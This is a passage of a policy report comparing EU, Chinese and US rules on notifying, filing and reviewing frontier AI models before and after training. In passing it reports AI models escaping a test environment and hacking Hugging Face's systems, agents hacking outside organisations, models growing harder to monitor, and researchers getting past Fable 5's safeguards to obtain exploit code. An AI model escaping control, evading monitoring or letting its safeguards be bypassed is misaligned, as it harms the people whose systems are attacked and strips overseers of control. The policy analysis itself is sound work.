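- Recital 97 adds that the duties for general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market.

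The Commission seems to be right that the duty to notify can apply during training. On a literal reading, a company that is still training a model is not a provider, does not have a general-purpose model and is doing exempt work. But that reading would give the words "will be met" in Article 52 very little effect, because most models have passed the threshold by the time they reach the market. It would also make little sense of Recital 112, which refers to companies that have not finished training. The notification rule is also more specific than the exclusion and deals directly with timing.

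The European Commission's guidelines quote the definition but do not explain how early notice fits with the exclusion. In practice, whether the Commission expects early notice depends on the company's intentions. It counts a model's life from the start of the main pre-training run, and when the rules took effect it expected notice even from companies that were only "planning on training" a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

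A test based on intention does not settle how to treat a model that a company has no plan to release. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A model that handles a company's customer complaints could well be covered. The case of a model that only helps researchers build the next one is less clear.

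In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that many such models are covered. His main argument relies on a different part of Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. A model that automates AI research needs tools and access to computers, so its developer has almost certainly built it into a system. A model not built into a system would remain outside the Act.

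Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, and a general-purpose model usually has several uses. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exceptions for scientific research do not fit how AI researchers now work, and proposes changes to the Act to give researchers more legal certainty.

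Pistillo's interpretation would cover some of the most important models, since companies often delay releasing their best ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. But he relies on a recital to extend Article 2, which, for general-purpose models, mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of putting a system into service also requires use "in the Union", so an American laboratory that used its model only in California could argue that the Act did not apply.

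The dispute gained a real example in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the incident to a research model that the company used only internally. Andrš warns companies not to assume that the Act does not apply to such models.

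The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the outlet that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

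The official was talking about escaped models. If the Commission applied the same approach to late notices under Article 52, a company that failed to notify it during training would risk a fine mainly after releasing the model, and might never face one if it abandoned the model.

### What happens after notice

A company does not need the Commission's approval to start or continue training. Article 52 sets no waiting period, so the company can begin training on the day it sends the notice. If the Commission refuses its request for an exception, the company can still train and release the model, but it must meet the duties in Article 55. These require it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attackers.

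The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet these duties, sets most of the deadlines. Under its safety and security chapter, a company has four weeks after notifying the Commission to complete a safety framework, then five business days to send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The framework must set points during the model's development, such as an amount of computation or a stage of training, at which the company will run lighter evaluations. The company must normally complete a fuller assessment and submit a report on the model before release.

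For the company with the 5 × 10^25 FLOP run, the schedule would look like this if it had signed the Code:

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Company settles its plan | Two weeks to notify |
| 3 February | Company sends its notice | Four weeks to complete its safety framework |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | The model's life begins, in the Commission's view |
| About 20 March | Computation passes 10^25 FLOP | The presumption of high-impact capabilities applies |
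| March to November | Training and testing | Lighter evaluations at the points set in the framework |
| 1 December | Release | Full assessment and model report due beforehand |

The presumption in Article 51 is based on computation already used, so the company sends its notice some weeks before its model formally enters the category. The European Commission nevertheless expects the systemic-risk assessment to cover the model's whole life, including the first weeks of training. A company that waited until 20 March to plan its first tests would risk not meeting that expectation.

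Signatories also promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, as Pistillo notes. This is similar to the duty in the April draft of SB 1047 not to start an unreasonably risky training run. Under the Code, the company makes this judgment itself and does not need the AI Office's agreement to continue. Its report on the model must also describe how it has used the model to develop other models and outline its plans for developing the model further over the next six months.

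A company that has not signed the Code must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission warns that such companies may get more requests for information and model access throughout a model's lifecycle. It also encourages all companies to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training. Officials could learn more from those conversations than from the notice, which does not have to describe any risks.

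Incident reports can reach the AI Office much faster than any of these documents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a deadline of two days when a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. It is less clear which lesser incidents companies must report. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act might not require companies to report similar incidents in future. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about a later incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

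### Practice since August 2025

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies that had trained, were training or planned to train a systemic-risk model for later release had until 16 August to notify the Commission. Companies with models already on the market have until August 2027 to bring them into line with the Act.

During the first year, the Commission could designate models and decide on exceptions, but it could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate models before release, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect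 AI models, block market access*). How far it can do this during development depends on the unsettled dispute over the research exclusion.

It is not publicly known how many models companies have notified the Commission of, or whether any notice arrived before training began. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but the Commission is not known to have done so, or to have designated a model, ruled on a claimed exception or penalised a late notice. Even a published list might reveal little about training in progress, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

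The AI Office appears to have its own view of which companies provide systemic-risk models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of such models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the EU authorities, had found the Office's approach before August "very cooperative". The requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

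The Commission's questions reported so far are about companies' conduct after they have a model, not about when they notify the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

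The same newsletter describes an open letter in which three European policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including claims about computation. This is a serious weakness for early notice in particular, because a company that underestimates its computation sends nothing for the AI Office to check. An employee could report the company through the European Commission's whistleblower tool, but otherwise the Office would have to learn of the training run from public information or its own inquiries.

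In the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, lawmakers left the conflict between early notice and the research exclusion to the European Commission and the courts. The Commission's current version of the Act marks no amendment to Article 52. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) shows that the Act still applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and much of the argument about internal use rests on that wording.

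The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Before issuing the guidelines, it received expert advice on the subject, including one of six reports on how to classify general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). It is not known to have proposed a different number. If it raised the threshold, companies whose models are no longer near the frontier would not need to claim an exception, but the Commission would lose early notice of their training runs.

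## Filing before public release in China

China's rules for generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public, so a developer can plan and train a model of any size without filing anything under them. But before a chatbot is released to the public in mainland China, the provider normally has to assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

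Reviewing a model at release lets officials question the finished model instead of judging a plan. It also fits the regulator's main worry, that a service might spread forbidden or false content or help people organise. A model can do little of either until the public can use it. Reviewing it this late does much less to prevent it from being stolen or escaping.

### From the April draft to the final rules

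The regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023. In the English translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, Article 2 covers "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as services offered to the public. On that reading, the rules would have applied to a laboratory as soon as it began research.

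Sun and Zeng argue in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that this common translation is misleading, because under the Chinese text the draft applies only to those who also serve the public. They seem to be right, since the original puts developing or using a product and serving the public into a single condition. On that reading, the draft would also not have covered a laboratory that kept its model to itself. But it set strict standards for how companies developed any model intended for the public.

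The final rules, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. The text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is looser on almost every point:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, in force since August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research not offered to the public | Not expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
| Training data | Provider must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
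| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though other laws' penalties apply |
| Issued by | The internet regulator | The regulator and six other departments |

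Fujio Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, traces this change to a dispute inside the Chinese state. He describes the internet regulator as the government arm of the Communist Party's propaganda apparatus, and thinks its draft provoked strong opposition from AI companies and other departments. About two weeks after the draft came out, Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, pointed out at a conference that language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, so a strict duty of accuracy could have kept all of them off the market. She wanted regulators to begin with illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying, the government researcher who later argued for a narrow high-risk category, raised a similar objection. Her institute belongs to the industry ministry, one of the seven bodies that issued the final rules.

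On 28 April the Party's Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI, building an environment for innovation and preventing risks. The regulator approved the revised text on 23 May, only six weeks after publishing the draft. Kawashima infers the drafters' motives mostly from this timing and from the changes in wording, but the final version's list of issuers also supports his inference, because it includes the departments responsible for science, industry and economic planning.

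The exclusion in Article 2 now covers companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the mainland public. It has no size limit, and it is clearer than the EU's research exclusion because it mentions use as well as development. A Chinese company that uses a model only to help its own staff build the next model has no obligations under these rules.

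### The assessment and the two filings

Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from 2018 rules on services such as blogs and chat. An open chatbot would normally qualify. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the assessment to such services while the draft was open for comment.

The rules do not define "the public". Sun and Zeng asked whether the draft would cover a service licensed to one company for internal use, or an open-source model that anyone can download. The Interim Measures exclude companies that use generative AI without serving the public, so they probably do not cover the internal service. It is unclear whether they cover the open-source model, and a laboratory that publishes weights without running a service could argue that it provides no service.

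A company that is covered has three things to do:

1. Assess the service's security under the 2018 rules, which aim to stop harmful information and uncontrolled mobilisation.
2. File its algorithm with the national regulator, under 2022 rules written for recommendation algorithms.
3. File the generative AI service itself, through the regulator's office in its province.

In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the last two steps a "dual filing" requirement. The company submits the service filing to the provincial office but completes it with the national regulator, which publishes the results.

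TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets the tests. Kawashima treats it as the working guide to the Interim Measures. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering the document's risk categories, and people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable.

A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on a random sample of at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses anything close to politics. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, builds on the same document.

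Officials also ask the models questions. Kawashima cites a July 2024 Financial Times report that, before a service opens, they check whether the model declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown or Xi Jinping's resemblance to Winnie the Pooh.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for finishing a filing. The average time in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026, helped by one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A Beijing company that started training on 1 March and wanted to launch its service on 1 December would need to file by about 1 October. The regulator might first learn of the model then, seven months after training began.

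### Rules on training that officials check later

Some of the provider's duties apply to work done well before release. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources for pre-training and later training, to respect intellectual property, and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. If people label the data, Article 8 requires providers to set clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check their work.

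Under TC260-003, the company must assess each source before collecting data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must check the data again after collection and filter all its training data for forbidden content, for example with keywords. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), advises providers to keep a ledger showing where their data came from and who owns the rights to it.

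These duties fall on "providers", meaning those who offer a service, so they don't apply to a company that trains a model and abandons it before launch. If a company plans to launch, it has to follow the rules from the start, although nobody will check until it files or an inspector asks. Article 19 requires providers to explain the sources and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work.

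Mistakes in the training data can be expensive to fix by the time a company files. If the model gives a bad answer, the company can add a filter or fine-tune it. But if the company cannot show that a large part of its data was lawful, it may have to repeat the pre-training. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a firm that helps foreign companies enter the market, warns that a model may not get through the filing if its developer leaves it until development is complete. A rule that applies at release can therefore influence a training run quite strongly, at least at a company that wants Chinese customers.

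Sun and Zeng expected this pressure to reach other developers, because a provider that builds on someone else's model would ask for guarantees in the contract. They thought open-source models would be a problem. Open-source developers often do not disclose all their training data, and several groups may have modified the same model in turn.

### Full filing, local registration and the numbers

A company whose application calls a filed model directly, for instance through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), registers with the local office instead of going through the longer national filing. A travel agency that puts a filed chatbot into its app would normally need only this registration. Once the app is running, the agency must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page, according to the Cyberspace Administration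 of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

The early totals below come from Cui (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The 2025 totals come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October figures come from the regulator's notice.

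| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Between the end of June and the end of October 2026, companies registered 357 applications and completed 257 filings. Beijing had about 30% of the filed models at the start of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

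The totals are a poor measure of how many powerful models China has. China Daily reports that the list includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, but a delivery company's model counts the same as one from a leading laboratory. The regulator's notices do not state how much computation each model's training used, so they would not help identify the largest training runs.

### Whether filing is approval

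On paper, filing is not a permit. Article 23 covers permits separately and requires them only where another law or regulation does. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules worldwide, classifies the filing as a business registration requirement. Article 17 does not state that a company must file before serving the public. The draft required an assessment and filing "before" a company did so, but the final version dropped that word. The 2022 algorithm rules allow a company to file up to 10 working days after its service starts.

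In practice, the regulator treats filing as a condition of launching a new public model. Officials question models before launch, which they would have little reason to do if they had to accept every complete filing. Apple's experience also suggests that filing is a condition of launch. According to Kawashima, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported in January 2025 that Apple could not offer its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in China because the government in effect banned foreign-made AI. By November 2026, the service had completed a filing that added Apple's tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

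Companies that skip the process can lose their users. Apple removed more than 100 generative AI apps from its Chinese app store in early August 2023, days before the Interim Measures took effect. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) says the regulator reported in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That total may include many kinds of violation, so it does not show how often officials punish a company just for failing to file.

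The growth in filings suggests that Chinese companies can get approval fairly easily, especially with officials in Beijing coaching applicants. But the published lists include only approved filings, so nobody outside the regulator knows how many companies it has turned away, or how many gave up or changed their models first.

For a public chatbot, filing works much like a licence, but with fewer protections for the applicant. The scholars' Model Law would set a deadline for permit decisions and require written reasons for a refusal, whereas Article 17 has no time limit, no list of grounds for refusal and no appeal. This gives the regulator more discretion over release than a formal permit might, but the regulator cannot use the filing to stop a training run.

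### What the tests look for

The assessment is mainly about content. Kawashima counts 29 types of risk in the parts of TC260-003 that define illegal and harmful information. They fall into four groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) observes in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements increasingly shape the design of AI systems as well as their operation.

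TC260-003 mentions catastrophic risks, telling providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test questions or pass marks for these risks. A model that refuses an obvious request for a weapon recipe might do well on the refusal test, but the test does not measure how much the model could help an expert who asked more cleverly. The document also does not require a test of whether a model working as an agent would evade its operators' control.

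The government's AI safety governance framework, first published in September 2024, covers a wider range of risks and suggests technical measures for each. Kawashima classifies it as soft law, so a company does not have to follow it to complete a filing.

### New rules in 2026

Recent changes have mostly extended the same approach to new products. The filings for September and October 2026 included three services that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction. Separate rules, which Han Kun summarises, have applied since July to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Companies offering these services must assess their security and report to the provincial office at launch, after a major technical change, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A draft from April on "digital humans", such as virtual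 presenters, would require an on-screen label throughout.

A change to ethics rules reaches further back. Since March 2026, universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies doing AI research have had to follow new measures on ethics review, under which an organisation's own committee reviews its projects. Three kinds of work also need a second review by experts:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect emotions or health;
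- algorithmic models that can guide public opinion;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is at stake.

The 2023 ethics rules already listed research and development of the last two kinds, so the work itself triggers the requirement, whether or not a public launch follows. A large language model could plausibly fall into the second category even if its laboratory has no plan to release it. The new measures let an organisation skip the expert review if it has already filed under the generative AI rules and that process included an ethics review. A laboratory that keeps its model private has no such filing, so it cannot use this exemption.

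## US government review before release

Once a company is ready to release a model, officials can test it instead of relying on a forecast made before training. For example, they can have it look for software flaws and count how many it finds. China's regulator already tests finished chatbots, mainly for forbidden content. American officials and legislators are more concerned with hacking, weapons and loss of control.

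A Senate bill of September 2025 would make pre-release tests of AI models compulsory, but it has not reached a vote. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 made them voluntary. Within a month of the order, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

### Compulsory testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

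Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. Their new bill puts testing first, and its stated purpose is to give Congress data so that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing".

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That would make the threshold much harder to update than the EU's, which the European Commission can itself change.

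The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to sophisticated attackers', and much of the work would be classified. The tests would estimate how likely a system was to escape human control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary or terrorist group, or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also cover "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Those last harms depend on how many people use a model and for what, so laboratory tests could reveal little about them.

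Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data, weights and details of its training. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test. Romney's bill of 2024 would have let an official prohibit such a release. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the department would give the developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. The bill also sets no time limit for testing, and it is unclear whether a company would have to wait for the results before going ahead.

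The bar on deployment does not cover a company's own use of its model, because the bill defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer". The duty to take part in the programme could begin before deployment, because a covered developer includes anyone who produces an advanced system for use in commerce, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". The department could therefore ask for data or unfinished weights during training, and a company that refused would risk the daily fine. A company might argue that it had no duty to comply until its run passed 10^26 operations, since the bill, like Executive Order 14110, defines a covered system as one that "was trained" above the threshold. The bill does not expressly require companies to announce a training run in advance, and it does not empower the department to delay or refuse one.

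Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering licensing requirements and automated monitoring of AI hardware. Congress might then pass a law that goes further. The department would also develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

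The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action since. It will lapse with the current Congress.

### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration took office opposed to rules of this kind. Its position began to shift in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

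Trump declined to sign a version of the order on 21 May. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to endanger that lead, according to PBS. He signed the final text on 2 June. It allowed the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from the 90 originally proposed, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick.

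The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to create a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Unlike a compute threshold, the benchmark directly measures the capabilities that worry officials. But it requires a model to test, and a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't determine whether its model is covered. The benchmark also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, two of the main concerns in Romney's bill.

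The departments also had to design a voluntary framework, through which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

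The 30 days come before release to the partners, so the public may have to wait longer, as Fenwick points out. Suppose a company starts training on 1 March, plans to give partners the model on 1 November, and plans a public launch on 1 December. Officials would get access from about 2 October, seven months after training began. The order has no provision for the company to notify them earlier. It also sets no date for access to a model that the company never shares, so it does little about internal use.

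Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence, advance clearance or permit for the release or "development" of new models. Including "development" means the order cannot be used to require a permit for training either. An article in Just Security argued that, even without section 3(c), the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it, and the order does not invoke one.

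### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the framework was ready. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

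At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also applied to the company's own foreign employees. The export control therefore restricted some internal use, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bar on deployment would not.

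The letter gave no details of the government's concern. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could check it.

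Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Bove (2026) described its return as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

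This episode complicates the case for testing finished models. In the weeks before Fable 5's release, the government took part in tests of its safeguards, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Three days after the launch, it acted in response to one outside report. Officials had plenty of measurements but no agreed rule for which result should stop a release. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A company's scale would not bind the government, but publishing it would at least let outsiders see when officials departed from it.

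### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After the company showed the government its launch plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group included around 20 companies.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards wider availability and argued that government control over access should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating. Gao Ya (高, 2026), a Chinese business journalist, described a larger role for officials in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reporting that they had to approve customers one by one. According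 to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request had held the model back for about 12 days.

### A framework the public cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

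The next day, officials went through it with more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Gao was less sure it was final, because participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting.

Much of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Employees' access would also be limited during the 30 days. It is unclear from the report whether this means the developer's own employees. If it does, theework would temporarily restrict internal use.

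Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, instead of early versions. This makes sense for testing because later training and safeguards can change the results. But it also means the option to ask about a model "under development" is unlikely to give the government much warning of a training run.

The framework excludes open models, which is odd because review before release matters most for weights that nobody can recall afterwards. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its closed models within hours. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft have argued that open models strengthen cyber defence and competition, but a 30-day test would not have to prevent their release.

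Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting, asking for its standards and the basis for the controls on Anthropic. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

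### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Formally, a company can release a model without government approval. The administration describes participation as voluntary, and the order supports that description by disclaiming any permit requirement. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the June request. Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days, but only to give foreigners access to two models it had already released.

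Critics focus on what happened rather than on the order's terms. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did, because the government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when a model can go on general sale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made much the same argument on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Its author had called the order an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and thought later events confirmed this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, an arbitrary system applied after the fact.

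The critics' account of June and July is more convincing. OpenAI received its request two weeks after its main competitor had lost its best models overnight, and it could hardly have ignored that example. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a model as a national security risk. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His use of "approve" suggests that he thought approval was necessary.

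This may not amount to a lasting system. Both interventions came before the framework was finished, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. According to an article in Lawfare, the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic for months over the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The Anthropic case may have had as much to do with that dispute as with any policy on releases.

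If officials can hold up a release without published rules, they can also ask for something in return for allowing it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue could demand changes to what its models are allowed to say. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party's national committee getting a new model before an election while its rival waits. Neither gives a real example. A formal licence could reduce the danger by setting criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. OpenAI is not known to have had any of these in June.

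Several critics therefore want a stronger law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approves of the order's basic structure but thinks it should have been mandatory. Anthropic objected to the loss of its own models but supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would allow emergency orders. Google would rather have an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, check voluntary safety audits.

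## Duties that begin when a company becomes a frontier developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require a company to follow safety and reporting rules from the time it trains a very large model. The rules apply to the company rather than to a particular training run or release. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply similar rules nationwide and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model.

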